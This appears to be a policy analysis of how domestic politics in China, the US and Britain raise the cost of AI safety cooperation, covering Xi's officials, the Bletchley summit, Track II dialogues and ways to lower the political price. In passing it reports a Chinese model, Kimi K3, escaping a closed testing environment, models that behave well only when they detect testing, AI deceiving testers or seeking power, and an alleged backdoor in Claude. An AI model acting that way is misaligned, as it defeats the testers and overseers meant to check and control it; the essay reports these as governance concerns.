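Xi Jinping has no opposition party to call him soft and no legislature that can cut off money for AI talks. But he governs through officials who compete for promotion, and the Chinese public has heard for years that the United States wants to hold their country back. Chinese officials suspect that safety talks could be another way to do that. There is almost no evidence that any of them has suffered politically for favouring talks, though such disputes would take place in private.

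Domestic pressure is easier to observe in Britain, where inviting China to the first global AI safety summit in 2023 caused an open dispute in the governing party.

### How a one-party state can punish softness

Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that most authoritarian leaders are accountable to domestic elites. Where a party or an army rules, senior officials can act together to remove a leader who embarrasses the country. The exceptions are rulers who personally control promotions and the security services, because their colleagues cannot safely plot against them.

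Chinese premier Zhu Rongji faced this kind of pressure in 1999. He flew to Washington that April with large trade concessions, hoping to settle the terms on which China would join the World Trade Organization. Bill Clinton turned him down, and American officials published a list of what Zhu had offered. Like the president in the Arctic experiment, Zhu had made a gesture and got no promise in return. Critics in China accused him of selling out the country, and ministries that protected state industries could now attack terms they had already disliked. Zhu kept his job, and the two governments reached a deal in November.

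Xi is probably safer than Zhu was. He has filled the leadership with allies, and China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, so he looks more like Weeks's exception. Officials below him are less safe, because one who proposes telling the Americans about an accident in a Chinese laboratory cannot be sure whether Xi will think it prudent or disloyal.

Public opinion matters too, although the government strongly influences it. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe gave Chinese citizens scenarios about territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more when their government did nothing after an explicit threat to use force. But they liked vague tough talk even when nothing followed it, and they approved more of restraint when the government said China would succeed later. If the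 same is true of AI, Chinese leaders could talk tough about American containment and still hold talks. The study was about islands and ships, though, and some respondents may have been careful about criticising their government.

### Safety as a cover for containment

In Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi called AI a "trusted tool for humanity" that must always stay under human control (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In the same passage, he asked countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Chinese officials use similar language about American export controls.

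He also celebrated a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Because China now has its own forum, a Chinese official can support AI safety without supporting talks with Washington.

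It is hard to tell how far Xi's fears match American ones. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him on the need to "forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, compiled such statements to show that China is willing to coordinate. But a scholar in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* points out that "control" has several meanings in Chinese AI policy, including political control and cybersecurity.

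State-linked media were blunter about the talks. Before the September round, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. The account does not formally speak for the government, so officials can let it voice a suspicion that they don't have to defend to the Americans.

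China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published a long article on AI in a magazine run by the country's internet regulator on September 13, the day after Amodei's call for a slowdown. The dangers it describes, as reported in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), come mainly from people using AI rather than from AI escaping human control. Chen wrote that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours cheaply, that foreign spies could use it to collect data, and that some countries could now find weaknesses in Chinese computer systems more easily. He also feared that countries ahead in AI would use national security as a reason to restrict technology and "monopolise" industry standards, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*.

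Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) describes an April article in which Chen had already listed the technology contest between great powers among six categories of threat to China, alongside terrorism and separatism. He would therefore probably see an exchange of testing methods partly as an intelligence risk. But his job is to look for foreign threats, and an American counterintelligence chief might write something similar.

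The most alarming official text came two months later, on November 16, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the pen name Qing Yuan. The article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop its own goals during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival.

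The same essay blamed "certain countries" for repeated rounds of export controls and for setting up exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It argued that falling trust between major powers had hindered cooperation on military AI, the sharing of open-source technology and joint risk assessment. It recommended starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. These subjects have little to do with a model escaping control, so the author may have thought that work on the main danger was not yet politically feasible.

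On November 27, the day set for the second round of the US-China dialogue, the journal's website ran a shorter version that kept the warning about human survival and dropped the attack on export controls. The omission might have been a courtesy to the Americans, or it might have had no diplomatic purpose, since the shorter version is mostly the first of the essay's three parts.

### Suspicion or a different view of the danger?

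Along with fear of containment, a belief that no AI crisis is near may explain China's coolness toward a slowdown. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect AI to start rapidly improving itself soon, and that policymakers seem to agree. These officials worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, emotional dependence on chatbots and social unrest.

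Chan's argument explains the lack of interest in a pause better than it explains the hostility to American proposals. It also fits some Chinese documents better than others. An official safety framework from September 2024 already said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and seek power, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The latest version, which is only guidance, mentions the risk of models deceiving their testers. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year.

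Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China combines the two explanations. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem (Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). That would explain why Chinese regulators write rules about runaway AI while state newspapers attack Americans who warn about it.

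### Ten days in September

American and Chinese statements about AI fed on each other in the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Several of these exchanges appear in The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026):

- **September 8:** Three American security agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models.
- **September 9:** China's commerce ministry responds to the accusation.
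- **September 12:** Amodei calls for slower AI development, but also says that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that chip restrictions should stay.
- **September 13:** Global Times, a state newspaper, calls his essay a "Cold War playbook". Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins".
- **September 14:** Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, condemns "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". China Daily calls the American executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance.
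- **By September 17:** Sacks says that China has already rejected slowing down.

Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo as saying that all parties should promote "open and inclusive" AI development. He did not reject any particular plan. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, read his remarks as a reply to how Americans had described China, not as a position on slowing AI down. If Sacks had this reply in mind, he was treating a complaint about containment as proof that China would never cooperate.

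Amodei's essay shows why this is hard to avoid. Promising to keep the American lead makes a slowdown easier to defend in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to see the whole proposal as an attempt to stay ahead. Leaving the promise out would help in Beijing but would expose the author to attack at home. The Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that treating China only as a rival may produce "domestic political consensus" in Washington but leaves less room to cooperate.

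Chinese writers who favor cooperation face the same problem at home. In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) argued for closer cooperation while accusing some American companies and politicians of trying to "smear" China's AI industry. The accusation keeps the argument from looking naive in China, but an American hawk could quote it as evidence of bad faith.

Still, the harsh words did not stop the September talks or Xi's visit. By November 2, the two countries had made more progress on AI than expected, according to Yicai Global's commentary *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026). Tough language may even help by protecting the people who attend the meetings.

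Restrictions probably do more damage than language. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that Bessent raised the idea of sanctioning Chinese AI companies after one of them, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the American frontier. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Each government could call its own steps security measures, and some may have been justified.

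### Officials, scholars and companies

Chinese scholars are generally more enthusiastic about cooperation than the government is in its official statements. In May 2026 Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed that China and the United States exchange incident reports and methods for testing and red-teaming models, as aisafetychina reported. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI, according to the Associated Press.

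None of this is government policy, and the scholars set their own conditions. Cai wrote that China would not accept a passive place in rules "defined unilaterally by the US", and that AI security should not become an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. Foreigners are also likely to overestimate Chinese support for cooperation, because the Chinese experts they meet at unofficial dialogues mostly favor dialogue.

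It can be hard to separate the views of officials from those of scholars. A May essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has long-standing ties to Chen's ministry, argued that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead the world toward effective AI governance. The essay could reflect a real difference of opinion inside the security services, or the ministry may be using its think tank to sound friendlier than its minister.

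Xiao comes closest to describing harm to individuals. She writes that experts need places to talk where taking part will not bring "political, regulatory, or reputational consequences" for them or their employers, and that some may worry about losing the chance to travel. She is writing about both countries and does not say that anyone in China has suffered for attending a meeting.

Chinese companies are cautious as well. In July 2026 a group from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first visit of this kind to China in seven years. It met officials and think tank experts, but the vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said the group did not get many of the meetings it wanted, including with some leading technology companies. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that analysts saw this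 as a sign that Beijing was becoming more selective about AI diplomacy.

The companies also had good commercial reasons to avoid the meeting. The commission regularly recommends restrictions on Chinese firms, and its visit came while the United States was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models. A company lawyer could have advised against meeting the commission without any instruction from the government.

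Outsiders cannot tell whether officials told the companies to refuse, whether Xi approved Chen's article, or whether the ministries disagree about what to offer the Americans. The Foreign Ministry led at Geneva and He's economic team leads now, which might reflect a struggle over who controls the talks or only that He was already negotiating about trade. No Chinese official is on public record attacking another for being soft on AI.

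### Is a concession cheaper for Xi?

China's government clearly faces less domestic pressure in one respect. Xi can approve an exchange without a vote, censors can remove criticism of it, and state media can present it as a success. Xi also has the final say, and his colleagues can hardly call him soft to his face.

This freedom has disadvantages in a negotiation. By Putnam's reasoning, a leader whom nobody can block at home wins fewer concessions from the other side. Xi could also abandon an agreement as easily as he made it, so American senators have less reason to trust that he will keep it.

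Central control also makes some kinds of cooperation harder. Xi can announce a principle himself, but an alert channel depends on engineers, company managers and local officials reporting their own failures to their superiors, who then have to tell the Americans. Each of them has more to lose than Xi does. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who had shared warnings about the virus that causes COVID-19. Schaefer thinks China's handling of the pandemic suggests that it would withhold information after a major AI incident.

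The concession Americans might value most is a limit on publishing powerful models for anyone to download, but even Xi may find this politically difficult. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, build on Chinese ones, and Xi has praised open source as something China offers the world. A limit agreed with Washington could look like giving up that position under pressure. Schaefer thinks a serious security incident could lead China to impose the limit for its own reasons.

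China's nuclear policy gives another reason for caution. In November 2021 Biden and Xi agreed to look into talks on strategic stability, but almost three years later *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) found little progress. Chinese officials wanted the United States to improve the political relationship first. Zhao argues that, to China's leaders, this means the United States must accept the legitimacy of their political system and respect China's core interests. Xi's conditions for cooperation may therefore depend less on his critics at home than on what he wants from Washington.

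Zhao also found that China's nuclear policy experts lost influence as Xi gathered power and the system became more closed and secretive. Many of them did not foresee the country's recent missile build-up. When foreign researchers discovered large new silo fields, Chinese state media said the silos were windmills.

If Xi makes AI decisions the same way, he will find it easy to make a concession once he wants to, but few people may be able to tell him why he should. AI policy is probably more open than nuclear policy, because companies and universities do most of the research and regulators consult them.

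### Britain's invitation to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed in September that China had been invited. He argued that Britain could not protect its people from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading AI countries.

This statement came at a bad time, because The Sunday Times had just revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. He denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case two years later. But Conservative MPs, including Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader whom Beijing had sanctioned, were already pressing ministers to call China a threat.

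Sunak was also vulnerable on China. When he ran for the party leadership in 2022, supporters of his rival, Liz Truss, accused him of being soft on the country, and he responded by calling it the biggest long-term threat to Britain. He used milder language once he was prime minister. Shortly before the summit, Truss, by then a former prime minister, urged him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and would not keep to anything it agreed.

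Her objection was about trust rather than giving away an advantage, and the summit consisted of speeches that would reveal few secrets. Sunak responded to her side of the party in a speech on October 26, acknowledging that some people wanted China excluded but saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers.

Ministers also limited China's invitation by reserving some sessions for like-minded countries. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day, when China signed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and AI companies, which agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China was not part of that agreement. Excluding China from work on testing had a security rationale, and it also gave Sunak an answer to his critics.

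The invitation seems to have done Sunak little harm. He didn't need a vote to invite China, and Truss had little credibility as a critic. Once China had signed the declaration, he could say that critics had been wrong to oppose the invitation and that skeptics had been wrong to think China would never agree to anything. But the declaration obliged Britain to do almost nothing, so a more demanding agreement would have been a harder test of domestic support.

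British governments did not build much on this opening. At the next summit, which Britain hosted with South Korea in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. Labour won power that July, and at the Paris summit in February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration. British officials said the text lacked practical detail and did not deal properly with national security, and they denied following Washington. In the same month, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

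Labour wanted better relations with Beijing. Keir Starmer went there in January 2026, the first visit by a British prime minister in eight years, but the trip was mainly about trade. Opponents at home were angrier about his government's approval of a huge new Chinese embassy in London than about AI. UK Parliament (2026) lists an oral question on July 22 about the call for "extensive international cooperation" on AI in Xi's July speech.

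Bletchley's most lasting effect on China may be the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned at the summit. The security ministry's think tank cited the report in May 2026 when calling for AI governance, and Xiao used its risk categories to propose an agenda for the US-China dialogue. Chinese experts can quote the report at home without seeming to repeat an American argument.

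Britain has since found a way to study Chinese AI without an invitation. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a closed environment in which the AI Security Institute was testing it, researchers told Reuters. Any government can test a model that its developer has published, and hawks have little reason to object. But the tests make the Chinese model safer only if the institute tells Moonshot what went wrong, and a minister would then have to defend helping a Chinese company.

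## How can leaders lower the political price of cooperating?

Most ways to limit the domestic political damage of cooperating either give opponents less to attack or win over people who distrust the president. The best evidence is for getting a respected legislator to vouch for a deal, because presidents have done this with arms treaties. Unofficial dialogues also have a long record, though most claims about their influence come from participants.

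Biden and Trump both presented AI talks with China as serving US interests, kept the talks narrow, and took tough measures against China at the same time, so we cannot tell from their record which of these methods helped.

### Presenting talks as self-interest

A president can tell hawks that talks help America rather than China. Bessent did this in May by describing talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors. In September he proposed cooperation while claiming first place for America, saying that Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

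Former officials also defend talks as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said talks are how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" and asked whether they wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

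That argument may reassure Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too. China's state security minister already worries about foreign spies using AI, and a Chinese engineer who thinks the Americans have come to look for weaknesses will probably tell them less.

Leaders can avoid this problem by talking about criminals and terrorists. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, found that Chinese regulators still concentrate on controlling information. It judged them unlikely to take up proposals about AI escaping human control, but possibly willing to accept joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. However, an agreement about criminals would not address the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

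*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggested that Trump could present an AI agreement as the kind of deal he likes to make, based on shared interests instead of shared values. Trump later agreed to talks, but the shock of Mythos explains the timing better than this framing does. Republican voters also responded well to a poll question in which Trump forced China to accept American rules, but the poll had no comparison group that saw neutral wording, so it cannot show how much the framing helped.

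### Narrowing the agenda

A short agenda limits what critics can accuse a president of giving away. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, tried to find out which topics might stay on the agenda despite the tension between the two countries. The newsletter ChinaTalk published the results in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

Kimmel questioned 13 people. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six came from unofficial dialogues on AI safety. Each person rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make real progress, and for value, meaning how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks. Four topics did best on the two scores combined:

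- the danger that current or near-future models could help people with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but they disagreed about what was feasible. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed a statement, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The participants in unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

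Different experience probably explains much of this gap. American officials have seen talks collapse for reasons unrelated to their subject. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate. People in unofficial dialogues meet Chinese experts who want to be there, and they don't need government approval for the result. The officials are therefore likely to be better judges of the political obstacles.

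The survey is very small. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating from 1 to 5, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, and the official group was entirely American. The ratings measure the chance of progress rather than the domestic reaction, so a topic could score well and still provoke opposition at home.

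The topics that scored highest are also among the riskiest to discuss in detail, because tests for weapons-related abilities can help people build weapons. Kimmel suggests that a working group begin with easy exchanges of information and move to technical cooperation later.

Some Chinese scholars want a narrow agenda too. Xiao Qian calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic, and Cai Cuihong would limit cooperation to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks and AI in nuclear command, as aisafetychina reported.

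But narrow talks may achieve little. Some hawks argue that both governments might want to talk without acting, because a meeting gives them something to announce at a summit and makes them look responsible. Kimmel accepts that this has happened before. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for its own companies. The agreement did not last, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. In 2023, when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

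The AI alert channel could fail in the same way. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has yet brought together the people who can test models and those with authority over national security. Even a well-chosen topic might therefore go to officials who can do little about it.

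### Pairing talks with tougher measures

Presidents who wanted arms treaties won hawks' support by backing new weapons. On AI, the obvious equivalent is tougher treatment of China, and the Trump administration has already done much of this. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House science office accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. A House committee also advanced the MATCH Act, which would align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, as Fudan University noted. In September, American agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies less than two weeks before Bessent announced progress on the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. New chip rules came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

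It is unclear whether these measures won any support for the talks. Sam Nunn and his colleagues told Carter what they wanted in return for backing SALT II, but no prominent China hawk in Congress has publicly offered to back AI talks in return for tighter chip controls. If the administration would have adopted the measures anyway, hawks could accept them and still oppose the talks. The measures may still have helped by making it hard to call the president soft on China in the same week.

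They also risk driving Beijing away. Analysts told CTV News that Bessent's threat to sanction Chinese AI companies could unravel the safety dialogue. The dialogue has continued so far, with the September round taking place despite the accusations and the Shenzhen meeting despite the chip rules.

This is only weakly reassuring, because China can keep attending meetings while offering less at them. American politicians can also cross China's limits without meaning to end a dialogue, as Pelosi did by visiting Taiwan. Using chip controls to win hawks' support for cooperation is awkward, because those controls are what China most wants the United States to remove.

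### Keeping chips out of the bargain

China could offer to do more on safety if the United States sold it better chips. Sheehan thinks the United States should refuse to bargain on those terms and walk away if that is all Chinese officials want. He argues that safety work is hard and keeps changing, so a government that does it as a half-hearted concession to a rival will do it badly.

Leaders also have a strong political reason to keep safety talks separate from chip sales. Members of both parties attack chip sales to China, but many of them accept talks about safety. Combining the two would make the talks as unpopular as the sales.

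Keeping export controls out of AI safety talks removes China's main reason to bargain, since the controls were what its officials wanted to discuss in Geneva. An American negotiator who won't discuss them has to hope that China wants safer AI for its own sake.

Kimmel also wants export controls to stay in the economic talks. But Bessent and He Lifeng lead both the economic and the AI talks, so the separation is mostly formal. Neither president has traded chips for safety commitments, so there is no evidence on whether China would have given more in return.

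### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer, whatever the other does, because it believes this protects its own security. The two governments would also exchange some information about new threats and how to detect and reduce dangerous abilities. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

Suppose American testers found that some models behave well only when they can tell they are being tested. Washington could ask American companies to check for this, and could warn Beijing about it in general terms. Beijing would then decide whether to ask Chinese companies to run the same check. Neither government could cheat, because there would be no agreement to break.

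Sheehan expects these exchanges to make models in both countries safer and to stop each government from assuming the worst about the other. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume it is taking none. He also wants Americans to study how China regulates AI. China requires developers to register and test many models, and experts from companies, universities and government write the technical standards. He does not want the United States to copy the system, which also controls speech.

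A president following this approach would have no concession to defend. Opponents could object to the meetings, but the United States would decide on its safety rules independently. But the approach may make those rules harder to pass. Many politicians and companies oppose domestic rules because China might not adopt them, and a president who acts regardless of China has no answer to that objection.

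*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) suggests a partial answer. The United States would set safety tests for all models, including Chinese ones, and websites that distribute models could host foreign ones only if they passed. China could build a similar system or rely on the American one. Hawks might support a rule that also restricts Chinese companies, although Beijing might call it another form of containment.

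Both ideas are still proposals. The two countries have each adopted some safety measures, but not as part of a plan like Sheehan's. He admits that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

### Unofficial dialogues

In an unofficial dialogue, also called Track II, scholars, former officials or company staff meet without speaking for their governments, so politicians can disown whatever the participants say. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has worked in government and takes part in one of these dialogues, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability". They can adopt ideas from the talks or ignore them.

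The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run the longest-running of these dialogues on AI since October 2019. It had held 12 rounds by early 2026, according to China Focus, and continued through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president. Private foundations fund it, so neither government can end it by cutting its budget. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading researchers, have met five times since October 2023. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West.

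It is harder to show that these meetings have influenced governments. The best example concerns military talks in general. Beijing cut off direct military talks in 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council after the cutoff, told NPR that American officials "floated some ideas" in unofficial dialogues about how to restart the talks, then negotiated through official channels (KPBS, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026). Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in 2023.

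Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, makes a stronger claim about AI, that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" outside government. But Shanahan took part in such dialogues himself. The statement also matched existing American policy, so Washington needed little persuading, though the dialogues may have done more to prepare the Chinese side. Beran's account is better evidence because she used the channel as an official and describes the steps, though she is about to lead an organisation that runs such dialogues.

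Even supporters of these dialogues say they have limits. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in one on economics and AI, says they can gain time and lay groundwork but cannot replace leadership from governments. Some participants say the Trump administration gives the meetings less attention than earlier administrations did. Yaqi Li argues in China Focus that the Americans who attend and the experts who brief Congress on AI mostly belong to separate professional circles. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes Americans doubt their independence.

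IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that participants might also spread dangerous know-how or disclose how capable their country's systems are. It recommends safer subjects, such as what companies have learned about assessing risks before releasing a model.

### When participants become the target

Unofficial contact protects presidents better than it protects participants. On April 29, 2026, Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of AI's dangers at the Capitol with two Western scientists and two Chinese experts. The Chinese experts were Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who studies technology policy, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

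Fox News described Tsinghua as "CCP-funded", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* reported that a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's "AI cooperation fantasy" dangerous. Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News. Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Domino Theory reported.

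Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor). About two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit to open an AI dialogue. Bessent called the planned talks one of the summit's three "most important achievements" and went on to lead them.

Xue had suggested that the two countries look for "safe zones" where their interests overlapped, including safety standards. Bessent was soon discussing something similar with Chinese officials. Sanders's critics evidently cared about who was talking to China and what the talks might mean for rules at home. He also wanted to pause construction of new data centres, which gave them another reason to attack him.

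A well-known senator can survive this kind of criticism. A young researcher who depends on federal grants might decide not to attend.

Official talks seem to attract less suspicion. A spokesman for a report alleging foreign influence on American campaigns against data centres said in an article by WHMI, a Michigan radio station, that the two governments might one day have to negotiate over AI safety. Until then, he wanted to keep foreign influence out of the debate. Kimmel argues that the two presidents give "top-cover" to everyone below them when they publicly endorse talks.

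### Secrecy

Opponents cannot attack a meeting they don't know about. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing to arrange Nixon's visit. Nixon then announced the trip before critics had time to organise against it.

AI companies have tried secrecy too. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics* reports that governments knew about the meetings, but the public learned of them only when the Financial Times revealed them in early 2024. The Michigan Star, a conservative American outlet, then published *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, which used the secrecy against the companies and described Tsinghua as "CCP-backed". Still, there is little sign that the exposure did the companies lasting harm, and official talks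 opened in Geneva a few months later.

The reaction can be much worse when a president is hiding something that people would oppose. After the press exposed Ronald Reagan's secret arms sales to Iran in November 1986, his approval rating fell from 67 to 46 percent within about a month in a New York Times/CBS News poll. Reagan had also broken his public promise not to make deals with terrorists, which contributed to the drop.

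Leaders would probably be safer announcing that an AI exchange exists and keeping the sensitive details confidential, as American officials did with the locks on nuclear weapons. Complete secrecy would also be hard to maintain, because the law requires the executive branch to report many agreements to Congress and any serious limit on AI would involve companies with thousands of employees.

### Third countries and multilateral bodies

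When the two sides meet in a third country, neither looks as if it is going to its rival for help. While officials met in Geneva in May 2024, American and Chinese experts with close government ties held a separate dialogue in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

Multilateral work can also make cooperation with China less conspicuous. In 2025, Singapore hosted a conference where researchers from rival countries worked on shared priorities for AI safety research, and 88 people from 11 countries signed the resulting document. An American scientist who signed it joined a large international group, which is easier to defend than a private arrangement with Beijing. Multilateral work can also have a legal advantage, because the Wolf Amendment restricts only NASA's bilateral work with China.

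Working through the United Nations, though, would probably make cooperation politically harder for Trump. He has rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and the Washington Post editorial about Sanders's panel noted that the Chinese guests wanted to involve the UN. China's new AI organisation would be even harder to defend at home, because none of its 29 founding signatories is a major Western democracy.

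Large bodies also have other priorities. Brookings reports that in consultations before a UN dialogue on AI in the summer of 2026, only governments put helping countries build their AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Edelman doubts that international organisations could keep up with the technology. He adds that talks between governments usually leave out companies, which hold much of the relevant knowledge.

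### Winning informed endorsers in Congress

A president can also seek an endorsement from someone sceptical colleagues trust, as Obama did with New START. No president has yet seriously tried this for an AI agreement with China.

Some lawmakers who might endorse cooperation are beginning to study AI safety. On November 19, 2026, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, including Nathaniel Moran of Texas, one of the three co-chairs. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that developers, independent experts and officials will brief the members. The caucus plans to work on legislation and responses to AI incidents, so joining it does not show that a member would support talks with Beijing.

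Visits to China could help legislators judge an agreement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* mentions that Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, was due to lead members of both parties to Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit. But Daines once worked in China and has long favoured contact with its leaders, so hawks would learn less from his support for an agreement than from that of John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China.

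An endorser like Moolenaar would probably ask for a lot in return, with tighter chip controls an obvious demand. The administration would also have to show him enough secret information to make an informed judgement. If he and his technical advisers read an American test before it went to China, he could tell colleagues whether it gave away anything useful, though he could not promise that Beijing would report its accidents.

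## How much of the failure to cooperate is due to domestic politics?

Making cooperation less politically risky helps only if political risk is what prevents it. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They had not publicly defined an incident or accepted any verifiable limit, and there was no public sign that they had exchanged testing methods. The reason may be that leaders fear looking soft. It may also be that nobody can verify a limit, that American leaders sincerely expect to win the AI race, that China won't negotiate while it is behind, or that neither government has the right people in the right offices.

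### Punishment that nobody sees

A leader who expects punishment for a deal usually avoids the deal, so the punishment never happens. Suppose a president could make ten different deals with China, each with a benefit to the president of 3.5 points. The first would do 1 point of political damage, the second 2 points, and so on up to 10. The president makes only the first three. Someone who studied those three would conclude that a deal with China does 2 points of damage on average, when the average for all ten is 5.5. There would be no record of the other seven, except perhaps an official's remark that they were unwise.

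Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes the same bias in research on audience costs. The historical record may also make doves' overtures to rivals look more effective than they are. If doves risk more by reaching out, they will tend to do it only when they expect a good response.

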